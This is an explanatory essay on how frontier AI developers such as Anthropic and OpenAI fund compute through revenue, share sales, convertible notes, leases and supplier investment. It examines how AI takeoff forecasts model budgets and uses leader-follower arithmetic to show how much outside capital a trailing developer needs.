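# Outside Capital and Own Earnings in Paying for Frontier AI Compute

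## How a frontier AI developer pays for compute

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. Their largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that they use to train models and run them for customers. They pay for it partly from sales and partly with money from shareholders, lenders, suppliers and parent companies, and the mix differs a good deal between developers. The mix matters for forecasts of AI progress because some forecasters expect the developer with the most revenue to outspend its rivals on compute and keep extending its lead. Whether that happens depends on whether the rivals' investors can make up for a large gap in revenue.

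### The loop, and where outside money enters it

The argument that the leading AI developer's lead will widen rests on a feedback loop. A developer sells access to its models and spends the revenue on compute, which lets it train better models, attract more customers and buy still more compute. If the developer with the most revenue (the leader) earns twice as much as another (a follower), it can buy about twice the compute. If the resulting better models then win customers from the follower, the leader's revenue becomes more than twice the follower's. Whether this ratio keeps growing, and how fast, depends on how much compute improves models and how much customers care about the improvement. Researchers try to estimate these effects with formal models of AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, partly because AI does the work of improving AI.

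OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that more capable models lead to better products, which bring more demand, usage and learning. In Business Chief's *Open AI CFO*, she describes a company where "revenue, reinvestment and capability advance together" and growth is "earned, not subsidised".

In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, more than it took in from all its customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of audited figures that put OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. Investors had to cover the difference between revenue and costs.

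Outside capital is money that investors, lenders, suppliers or states provide in exchange for shares, repayment or other rights. It enters the loop at the step from revenue to compute, because a developer can rent chips with it just as it can with revenue. A follower with half the leader's revenue can therefore match the leader's compute if it raises enough outside capital. The other steps don't change, since money alone doesn't make a training run succeed or a customer switch. The leader can also raise money, presumably on better terms because investors can see its sales. Outside capital could therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on how much each developer raises.

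### The sources of money, and who loses if revenue disappoints

A developer pays for compute from its own earnings when it uses the cash left from sales after its other running costs. If revenue falls short, the developer has less to spend and its shareholders are poorer, but it has no lender to repay. Quartz (2026), reporting on work by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, says early AI development relied largely on such internal funds, with debt and more complicated arrangements coming later. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees likewise expect firms to move from operating cash flows to debt because they need such large sums.

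That history fits the big technology companies better than the start-ups, which relied on investors' money from the beginning. If anything, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has moved in the opposite direction. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company's compute costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later.

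A developer can also sell new shares. It never has to repay the buyers, who get part of the company and lose money if their shares end up worth less than they paid. A state's investment fund that buys shares is in the same position as any other shareholder. Some of the money in a share sale can go to existing shareholders instead of the developer. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, buyers paid $81.3 billion for shares, and about $79.4 billion of that was due to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The rest was for existing shareholders who sold some of their holdings, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company receives nothing from those sales.

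Convertible notes are loans that the lender may swap for shares. Holders swap them if the developer does well, which leaves the other shareholders with a smaller percentage of a bigger company. If it does badly, holders can keep their notes and claim repayment ahead of the shareholders, losing only what the developer cannot repay. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes in mid-2026 and could draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

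Ordinary loans and bonds do not include such an option. The developer owes interest and repayment on fixed dates regardless of its sales, so a modest sales shortfall hurts only the shareholders. Lenders start to lose money when the developer cannot pay.

Under a lease, the developer rents chips or whole data centres that someone else owns. The owner has often borrowed to buy them through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to raise debt, hold the chips and rent them out. Hindustan Times reports that one such deal for Anthropic, called Big Sky by its backers, raised $35 billion, and that Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The developer owes the rent even if its revenue falls short of expectations. If it stops paying, the guarantor must cover the debt it guaranteed, and the vehicle's lenders bear any remaining losses, starting with junior lenders, who are repaid last.

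*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, another BIS study, calls such obligations "shadow borrowing", which is economically close to debt but largely off corporate balance sheets. A developer can therefore report very little debt and still depend heavily on borrowed money.

Suppliers also invest in developers. Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips, design them or rent out computing capacity. When a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, the arrangement is called circular financing. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom* describes how money that Nvidia invests in OpenAI can return to Nvidia as revenue. A supplier in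 this position can lose money on its shares in the developer and also lose the developer's orders.

The last source of money is a parent company. Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising revenue without an outside investor's approval. If the spending loses money, the parent's shareholders bear the loss, including those who bought shares for the advertising business. Even these companies' earnings have limits, and in October 2026 Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

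### Reading the figures

Reports of how much a developer earns, loses or spends on compute often use similar names for different measures, and for companies growing this fast, those measures give very different figures.

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period, while a run rate scales a recent short period up to a year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by taking the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplying by 13, and adding twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public). The Tech Portal puts revenue for the last three of those months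 at $16.96 billion, which comes to about $68 billion when multiplied by four. Both annual figures are correct, so comparing one developer's run rate with another's booked revenue can easily give a false picture of whether either is ahead.

A developer's earnings can differ widely depending on the measure. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including rented compute. Net profit also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. Operating cash flow is the money that came in from running the business minus the money that went out. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' account of the filing. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to Zvi's account.

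Most of that net loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes and similar instruments. If investors lend a company $1 billion on notes they can swap for a fixed number of shares, and those shares rise in value to $5 billion, the company owes them something worth about $5 billion. If it carries the notes at market value, it must record a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid out nothing. The loss reflects the stake the noteholders could take in the company, which would dilute the other shareholders, but it doesn't affect how many chips the company can rent this year.

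Cash flow can also exceed operating profit because some running costs, such as shares granted to staff and wear on equipment, involve no payment. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

A company can have positive operating cash flow and no retained earnings, because retained earnings are the running total of all net profits and losses since the company began, less any dividends. Anthropic's total at the end of June 2026 was a deficit of $132.9 billion, of which $113.2 billion came from changes in the value of notes and similar liabilities, according to the filing quoted by Zvi. The remaining $20 billion or so reflects earlier operating losses and other charges. A few good quarters will not erase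 this deficit, but Anthropic does not need to erase it to pay suppliers, because it pays them in cash.

A better test of whether a developer funds itself is to compare its compute bill with its revenue minus all other running costs. According to CNN Chile's figures for January to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and running costs other than compute of $15.7 billion. The remaining $17.5 billion covered about 93% of its $18.8 billion compute bill. The share was somewhat higher in cash terms because some of the other costs involved no payment.

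By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion on net. Headlines about funding rounds report the money raised, and sometimes include money that is only promised. Hindustan Times notes, for example, that Google's further $20 billion for Anthropic depends on performance targets. Money from investors pays for compute only when the developer spends it, and a large reserve may matter more as reassurance to suppliers who are about to sign long contracts.

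A compute commitment is a contract to pay for capacity in future years, often whether or not the developer uses it, so commitments are best counted separately from compute already used. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic had a nine-month compute bill of $18.8 billion and had also signed purchase and lease contracts for about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that total, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months and about half before the end of 2030. The company's cash would cover nearly twice the first year's payments, but only about 15% of the total. Such totals also depend on which agreements are included. According to The Indian Express, The New York Times reached a figure of up to $807 billion from the October version of the filing, but only by including conditional agreements that may never come into force.

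Developers sign contracts so far ahead because buying compute at short notice costs more. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and CNN Chile gives this as a main reason for that quarter's operating loss. A developer therefore commits to compute based on the revenue it expects, and its suppliers and lenders have to find that forecast believable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that getting the growth rate wrong by a single year could bankrupt a company that buys this way. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* covers a study by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who argues that companies competing for a few dominant positions will tend to over-commit.

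### The developers

Six companies account for most of the evidence on how outside money and own earnings compare.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models, rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and has been a listed company since November 2026.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has put off its own stock-market listing until 2027.
- Google, part of Alphabet, makes the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents capacity to other developers.
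- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models.
- SpaceX, the rocket company, also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models.

Only revenue from AI counts toward the loop, because better models raise it directly. Google's and Meta's advertising income is far larger than anything Anthropic or OpenAI earns, but it works more like outside funding because it pays for compute whether or not their models attract customers.

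The leader in revenue does not have to lead in capability or compute. Zvi judged that Anthropic's models fell behind its rivals' in practical quality during the third quarter of 2026 and recovered with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47% that quarter. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), Anthropic has committed money to suppliers including SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and also builds competing models.

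## Who pays for compute in models of AI takeoff

Very few models of AI takeoff include a developer's budget. Three of the five main models project compute from past growth or from what chip factories can make, and don't specify who pays for it. In a fourth, an investor acting for the whole economy decides how much to spend on compute. The fifth allows a developer's revenue to pay for its compute, but that part of the model has no numbers. None of the five has two competing developers with separate budgets, so none can be used to show whether a leader's revenue advantage increases its lead in compute. The claim that it does comes from less formal writing, which is mostly about growth and scale and only occasionally about money.

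### Compute that follows a trend

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, and guesses that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much of it as 20% automation. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three things:

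effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

A budget would have to enter through the last factor, which Davidson splits in two:

dollars spent on the run = world spending on computation × share of the world's computation in that run

He then sets a growth rate for each part by hand. The rates jump at a moment he calls "wake up", when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies realize how much advanced AI could be worth to them. He assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He expects a jump because, when he wrote, tens of billions of dollars a year were going into a technology that might add tens of trillions to world output.

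In Davidson's model, world spending on computation doubles about every three years after wake-up. The largest training run's share of the world's computation roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, which Davidson thinks is realistically about 10%. The tripling is uncertain, because his figures are inconsistent. The summary also gives a continuous growth rate of 72%, which compounds to only about a doubling each year. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives 75% in one passage and 110% in another, and only the 110% rate produces a tripling.

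In the full report, Davidson bases the three-year doubling on evidence about manufacturing rather than finance: how fast the chip manufacturer TSMC has increased its revenue, how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, and how long it takes to build a chip factory. He averages his estimates from the three and gets growth of about 22% a year. He believes that chip supply, rather than willingness to pay, will limit compute after wake-up. He also ignores the rise in chip prices that so much demand would cause.

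That simplification does little harm to a forecast of world compute, but it would matter a great deal to a follower. If chip production is limited, a follower that raises money from investors can get more chips only by outbidding another buyer. If every developer raises money at once, much of it may go into higher chip prices.

Davidson says in a footnote that AI organisations might reinvest revenue from their products, or impressive demonstrations might attract outside investment, and that he models neither in detail. A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, shows a loop from better AI through automated tasks and economic impact to "more investment" and back to better AI, but does not specify where the investment comes from.

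Income affects spending in the model only through world GDP, which AI automation raises. If GDP growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest training run would also rise by four percentage points. The share of world income that any one developer earns makes no difference. Bio Anchors, the earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra that Davidson set out to extend, uses a simpler rule, in which spending on a training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP and then grows by 3% a year.

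Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works from factories too. His forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress up to the end of 2027. He counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. He expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as many, with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main bottlenecks. The world's stock of compute then grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading developer's share of that stock also grows, by about half each year, as compute concentrates in a few companies:

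growth of the leader's compute = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

Dean calculates the leader's spending from its growth in compute. Since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, a 3.4-fold annual increase in compute means roughly a 2.4-fold increase in cost. He projects revenue separately, by extending OpenAI's growth in 2023 and 2024 and assuming it slows somewhat.

| Leading developer in Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
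|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Compute cost | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |

Over the first three years, the leading developer spends $4.8 billion more on compute than it earns in revenue, even before salaries, so somebody else must be covering the difference. In this forecast, revenue overtakes compute spending in 2026, and the developer becomes able to pay for its own compute. Dean doesn't require revenue to cover compute, and his compute figures would be the same if revenue were half as large.

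The figures for 2025 turned out close to OpenAI's audited revenue and its payments to Microsoft. Dean's figures for 2026 look a little low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending.

Davidson's full takeoff report describes a scenario in which one large actor makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and uses it for a training run 100 times larger than any before. In Dean's forecast, the world spends $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, about thirteen times the leading developer's revenue. No developer could buy most of that from its own sales, so such a training run would depend on outside capital or a government.

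### Revenue as a sign of capability

The AI Futures Model, which forecasters involved in AI 2027 released in December 2025 and updated in August 2026, treats compute the same way. It takes a series for compute growth as an input and does not derive it from anyone's finances. The August version also includes the leading developer's revenue, but uses it to estimate when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, not to set a compute budget. An AI meets this milestone if the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

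They start from the observation that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. As a formula:

revenue = today's revenue × 10^(index points gained ÷ 15)

Next, forecasters guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when Automated Coder arrives. The formula converts that guess into a level of capability, and the rest of the model gives the date when AI reaches it. Suppose the leader has annualised revenue of $70 billion and a forecaster guesses that it would have $700 billion at the milestone. AI would then need to gain 15 more index points, which would take about a year at the recent pace of 15 points a year.

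Forecasting revenue from the capability index, instead of extrapolating it over time, makes it possible to account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or for AI speeding up its own development, either of which would move the date. The forecast also has revenue growth slowing, and its median estimates for the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year, not the tenfold used in the example. At those rates, the wait in the example would be roughly fourteen to seventeen months instead of twelve.

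They date the milestone using revenue, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up software engineers. They give the speed-up the most weight. Revenue also depends on profit margins and how much compute a developer devotes to serving customers, which they can account for only through their choice of parameters. Over short periods, revenue can also move independently of capability, as Anthropic's seems to have done in the third quarter of 2026.

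Revenue has no effect on compute in the model. If the leading developer's sales doubled with no change in its AI models, a forecaster might want to refit the curve, but the simulated developer would not buy more chips. The model also simulates only the leading developer's training run, so it includes no rival that might raise money to match it.

### An investor for the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) treats investment as endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it from other quantities. GATE combines an account of how compute improves AI with models of automation and economic growth. More compute leads to more automation, which raises economic output, and part of that output can be invested in more compute.

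Growth models of this kind usually have one imaginary investor who controls everything the economy produces and decides how much of it to consume each year. In the textbook version, the investor picks the plan that maximises

u(C₁) + β·u(C₂) + β²·u(C₃) + …, with C + I = Y in every year

where Y is output, C is consumption and I is investment, including investment in compute. The function u measures how much people value their consumption, and β is a number slightly below 1 that gives later years less weight. The investor builds a data centre if the extra output it brings later is worth more than the consumption people give up now. GATE also has adjustment costs, which make a rapid increase in investment more expensive than a gradual one.

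An investor like this can draw on the wages and profits of every other industry, so AI developers' current earnings do not limit its spending. In effect, outside capital is available in any amount if the expected return is high enough. The self-funding assumption, that a developer can spend only its own earnings on compute, is the opposite extreme. Real developers are in between, because they can raise money well ahead of revenue but must first persuade investors to provide it.

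Assuming a single economy-wide investor is a reasonable way to estimate how much the world as a whole will put into AI. It doesn't help compare leaders and followers, because such an investor has no reason to care which company owns the chips. Two developers in a race may each build what one could have built for both, and each may find investors who think it will win. An investor who owned both companies would probably not pay to build the same thing twice.

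### A developer that spends its revenue

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling a developer that funds itself from its own earnings. The paper analyses when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers. Its main tool is the elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's strength.

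Most of the paper holds compute fixed and looks at a software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms and these make AI better again. One section adds economic loops, where capability raises output and output pays for more compute and data. Progress then accelerates if

software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through compute for research > 1

The authors write output as Y and let it stand either for GDP or for "the revenue of a single AI firm". New compute rises one-for-one with Y, so a firm with 1% more revenue adds 1% more compute that year. A simple rule with this property is

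new compute each year = s × revenue

where s is a constant. The loop through training compute is strong enough to accelerate alone if the elasticity of revenue to capability, multiplied by the elasticity of capability to training compute, exceeds 1.

For a single firm, the rule that compute spending rises in proportion to revenue is similar to the self-funding assumption but slightly weaker. Suppose investors add two dollars for every dollar a developer earns. The developer can then spend up to three times its revenue on compute, and 1% more revenue still brings 1% more compute. The rule would fail if investors gave a follower more money per dollar of revenue than they gave the leader, which the follower would need to keep up.

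In listing the data they would like to have, Cunningham and colleagues also define Y as the budget an AI firm can spend on data, compute and researchers, whether the money comes from sales or fundraising. They do not claim that developers actually fund themselves from their own earnings, and they add that investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, finance most of these budgets. They would like to see estimates of how a developer's cost of raising money changes as its models improve. On this reading, a better model can help its developer raise money for compute before the model has any customers.

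So none of the five models strictly assumes self-funding, and the one that can accommodate it has no estimate for the economic loops. The paper presenting that model calibrates only the software loop, mostly for simplicity and on the expectation that larger economic loops would be slower. In that calibration, the software loop would sustain an acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by 15%. The paper's rough estimate is 9%, and it says even that is probably too high.

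The strength of the loop through training compute can still be estimated crudely. The data that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more index points. In the AI Futures analysis, 15 more points went with ten times the revenue. Ten times the compute therefore goes with ten times the revenue, which puts the loop's strength at almost exactly 1. At that strength, two self-funded developers of different sizes would keep the same ratio of compute, while the larger would pull away if the strength were any higher. With revenue growth of five- to sevenfold a year, the loop is weaker, at about 0.7 to 0.84.

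The software loop would add to this. At 9% per index point, its strength is about 0.6, enough to raise the total above 1 even with the slower revenue growth. The larger developer would then probably pull ahead if each kept its algorithms to itself.

These numbers are weak evidence of how revenue responds to capability. The revenue figures come from years when people and companies were still learning what to use AI for, and some of the growth would have happened without better models. They also describe the leading developer in a fast-growing market, so they are poor evidence about two developers competing for the same customers. In that case, a small difference in quality might shift a lot of revenue or hardly any. The numbers are still some evidence that fairly small changes in how revenue responds to capability could determine whether a self-funded leader pulls away.

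### Where the widening-lead argument comes from

In 2008, before any of these models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could outgrow all the others. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could quickly take a single project from obscurity to overwhelming power. Hanson expected useful innovations to come from many projects and spread between them, so that none would get very far ahead. They disagreed mainly about whether knowledge stays with the project that discovers it, and neither based his case on who could afford more computers.

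Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued in a 2019 essay, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", that a project might end up decisively ahead even if AI took years to transform the world. Forethought, a research organisation, has since made a related argument about countries. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country that starts ahead can keep extending its lead without taking anything from the others.

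Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that large gaps in capability could open up during an acceleration between developers with small differences in technical skill.

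Scale is more prominent in a comment thread on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo belongs to. One reader expected many AI systems of different sizes to compete for compute, and pointed out that new models regularly overtake old ones. Kokotajlo thought that returns to scale in AI were strong, that "winner-take-all dynamics will intensify" once an intelligence explosion began, and that small outfits would find it very hard to compete with giant data centres and training runs. Even so, the group's war games usually include a handful of companies close behind the leader. A follower whose investors have bought it a giant data centre is not a small outfit, so returns to scale are at least as much a reason for followers to raise a lot of money as a reason to expect them to lose.

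Outside capital can help a follower offset a lead that comes from buying more chips. It helps much less if the leader pulls away because its AI finds better algorithms on the chips it already has. The follower can buy more compute to make up for worse algorithms, but it would need more and more as the gap widened, unless the leader's algorithms leaked.

Among these works, Dean's projections give the most concrete version of the reply that investors would back rivals. He projected several developers' shares of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI as an illustrative leader. For Google and Meta, he counted only the compute they use to develop general AI. The last two columns compare OpenAI's compute with each rival's.

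| Developer | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | OpenAI's multiple, 2024 | OpenAI's multiple, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | – | – |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Dean did not derive these shares from budgets, but he gives reasons for some of them. He thought Anthropic had slightly less compute than OpenAI in 2024 because it had lower revenue and fewer users "and therefore access to capital". If investors behave like that, outside money follows revenue and adds to the leader's advantage. But he also expected backers to help the leader's rivals. Amazon would build aggressively for Anthropic, as Microsoft would for OpenAI, and xAI would gain on the leader with "decent AI revenue and Elon Musk's backing". He expected Meta to lose ground to OpenAI despite its large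 advertising business, because its AI revenue would be too low to justify spending as aggressively as the others.

Anthropic has since done better than he projected, at least on the third-party forecasts that Epoch AI cites, which put both it and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity each.

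## How much outside money a follower needs

None of those models gives two competing developers separate budgets, but a few lines of arithmetic can. The example below is an illustration and comes from no published source. Its dollar figures are hypothetical and in billions a year.

Each of two developers, a leader and a follower, has a yearly compute budget of

S = aR + E

where R is the developer's revenue, a is the share of revenue it spends on compute, and E is the outside capital it spends on compute. Both rent all their compute by the year at the same price, so twice the spending gets twice the compute. If s is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, then in the following year

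leader's revenue ÷ follower's revenue = s^(1+g)

The number g measures how strongly customers favour the developer with more compute. A leader with twice the follower's compute earns twice the follower's revenue if g is 0, 2.8 times as much if g is 0.5, and less than twice as much if g is negative.

### Two developers without investors

If neither developer raises outside money and both spend the same share of revenue on compute, their compute ratio equals their revenue ratio. That ratio is the previous year's compute ratio raised to the power 1+g.

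With g = 0 the ratio never changes, however fast the market grows. If the leader spends 40, the follower spends 20 and the market doubles every year, they spend 80 and 40 a year later, then 160 and 80. The gap in dollars grows from 20 to 40 to 80, but a constant ratio of compute means a constant difference in capability if, as the AI Futures Project assumes, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At about 15 points per tenfold increase, twice the compute adds 4.5 points if both developers have equally good algorithms. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the leader is about four months ahead.

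With g = 0.5, a leader that starts with twice the follower's compute has 2.8 times as much after one year, 4.8 times after two and 10.4 times after three. By the same calculation, the follower is then about 13 months behind.

### Holding the ratio and closing the gap

Outside capital could cancel the leader's revenue advantage in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense it holds the ratio, so that the follower's compute stays the same fraction of the leader's. In the strong sense it closes the gap, and both have the same compute. For a target ratio s, the follower has to raise

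E_F = (aR_L + E_L)/s − aR_F

where L and F mark the leader's and the follower's figures. The first term is the total the follower needs to spend, and the second is what it can pay from its own earnings.

Take g = 0.5 and a leader that had twice the follower's compute last year. It now earns 2.8 times as much, so if it can spend 40 from revenue on compute, the follower can spend 14.1. The follower then needs to raise these amounts:

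| | Leader raises nothing | Leader raises 60 |
|---|---|---|
| To hold the ratio at 2 | 5.9 | 35.9 |
| To close the gap | 25.9 | 85.9 |

If the leader raises nothing, the follower needs only a little outside money to hold the ratio, enough to cover the shortfall from the leader's higher revenue. If the leader raises 60 from investors, the follower needs another 30, five times that shortfall. The leader's access to investors can therefore matter more than its earnings, and a follower that looked only at the leader's revenue would underestimate the outside money it needs by a factor of about six.

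Even if the follower raises its money first, the amount it needs will grow if the leader then raises more. For every further dollar the leader raises, the follower needs another 50 cents to hold the ratio at 2, or another dollar to close the gap.

One big advantage of closing the gap in this model is that the follower only has to do it once. Equal compute brings equal revenue the next year, and from then on the follower needs no more outside money than the leader. Real customers would probably take longer to switch, so investors might have to pay for several years of parity before revenue caught up. A follower that only maintains its ratio of compute to the leader's still earns 35% of the leader's revenue the next year and has to raise money from its investors again, and more of it if the market has grown.

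### What the follower has to sell

So far the follower can raise whatever it needs. Suppose instead that investors value a company at some multiple k of its revenue, and that the company sells them a fraction d of itself. Then

E = dkR, and so S = (a + dk)R

If a, d and k are the same for both developers, the bracket cancels out of the ratio. Outside money lets both developers buy more chips, but the leader still has 2.8 times the follower's compute, as it would without investors.

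Suppose a is 0.5, close to the share of revenue that Anthropic had left for compute after its other running costs in the first nine months of 2026. The leader's revenue is then 80 and the follower's is 28.3. If investors value both at 15 times revenue, the leader is worth 1,200 and raises its 60 by selling 5% of itself. The follower is worth 424, so selling 5% raises only 21.2, but it needs 35.9 to hold the ratio. It has to sell 8.5% instead, or sell 5% at about 25 times revenue. To close the gap, it has to sell 20%, or sell 5% at about 61 times revenue.

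Investors will pay a higher multiple of revenue for a small company than for a big one if they expect the small one to grow faster, but investors who believe in the feedback loop should expect the leader to grow faster. When both developers raise money on equal terms in this example, the ratio of the leader's revenue to the follower's rises from 2.8 to 4.8 in a year, so the leader's growth factor is 1.7 times the follower's. If investors price both companies on next year's revenue and still value the leader at 15 times its current revenue, they value the follower at only about 9 times. Selling 5% then brings the follower 12.6, and the leader ends up with 3.7 times the follower's compute. That is worse for the follower than if neither had raised money, and the revenue ratio the year after would be 7.2, higher than the investors had forecast.

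*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gets a similar result from a model of two competing economies. When investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, it amplifies the leader's technological advantage, and when it responds slowly, the follower has time to catch up. The economies in the model are blocs of countries, so the parallel with companies is loose, but the result is a good reason not to assume that efficient capital markets help the follower.

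Sytsma also finds that followers gain much more by acting while the gap is small, and the same is true here. If the follower spends a year raising money on the leader's terms, the revenue ratio rises to 4.8. Against a leader of the same size as before, the follower must then sell 16.5% of the company, instead of 8.5%, to return to a compute ratio of 2. The dollar amount it needs rises only from 35.9 to 41.6, but the follower is now a much smaller company relative to the leader.

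This arithmetic does not apply to a follower with a rich parent company, such as Google or Meta, because its E does not depend on AI revenue. Lenders don't necessarily set their rates by revenue either, but they expect to be repaid. A loan of 35.9 at 8% would cost the follower 2.9 a year in interest, a fifth of what it can spend on compute from its own earnings.

### How strongly revenue follows compute

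No published study appears to estimate g, which is how much a developer's revenue responds to having more compute or a better model than its rivals. The amount the follower needs depends less on g than one might expect. The table holds the leader's spending at 100 (40 from revenue and 60 from investors) and last year's compute ratio at 2. The percentages are the stake the follower must sell at a valuation of 15 times revenue, while the leader sells 5%.

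| g | Revenue ratio | Raised to hold the ratio | Raised to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.7 | 27.0 (3.9%) | 77.0 (11%) |
| 0 | 2.0 | 30.0 (5%) | 80.0 (13%) |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 35.9 (8.5%) | 85.9 (20%) |
| 1 | 4.0 | 40.0 (13%) | 90.0 (30%) |

So g mostly affects how much of the company the follower has to give up. If the follower holds the ratio, that share more than triples from the top row to the bottom row.

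Trends over time suggest that g is about zero or slightly negative, because the crude estimate of 0.7 to 1 for the strength of the loop through training compute is also an estimate of 1+g. OpenAI's own figures give almost the same answer. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That is a 9.5-fold increase, while annualised revenue rose tenfold from $2 billion to over $20 billion, which gives an exponent of 1.02. But gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computation per watt. If computation per watt rose by a third each year, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold and the exponent is about 0.8.

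Such trends are weak evidence about two developers competing for customers, though, and it's unclear what causes what. Friar believes more compute would have brought faster adoption, which suggests OpenAI was short of capacity to serve customers. In that case, part of the revenue increase from extra chips came from having more to sell rather than from better models.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, come closer to observing how customers choose. Much of their data is from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token, a short chunk of text. Across 152 models, each extra point on an intelligence index was associated with a 3.9% higher price, which would compound to nearly 50% for a ten-point advantage. This is evidence that customers pay for quality, but it doesn't show how many of them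 switch to the better model.

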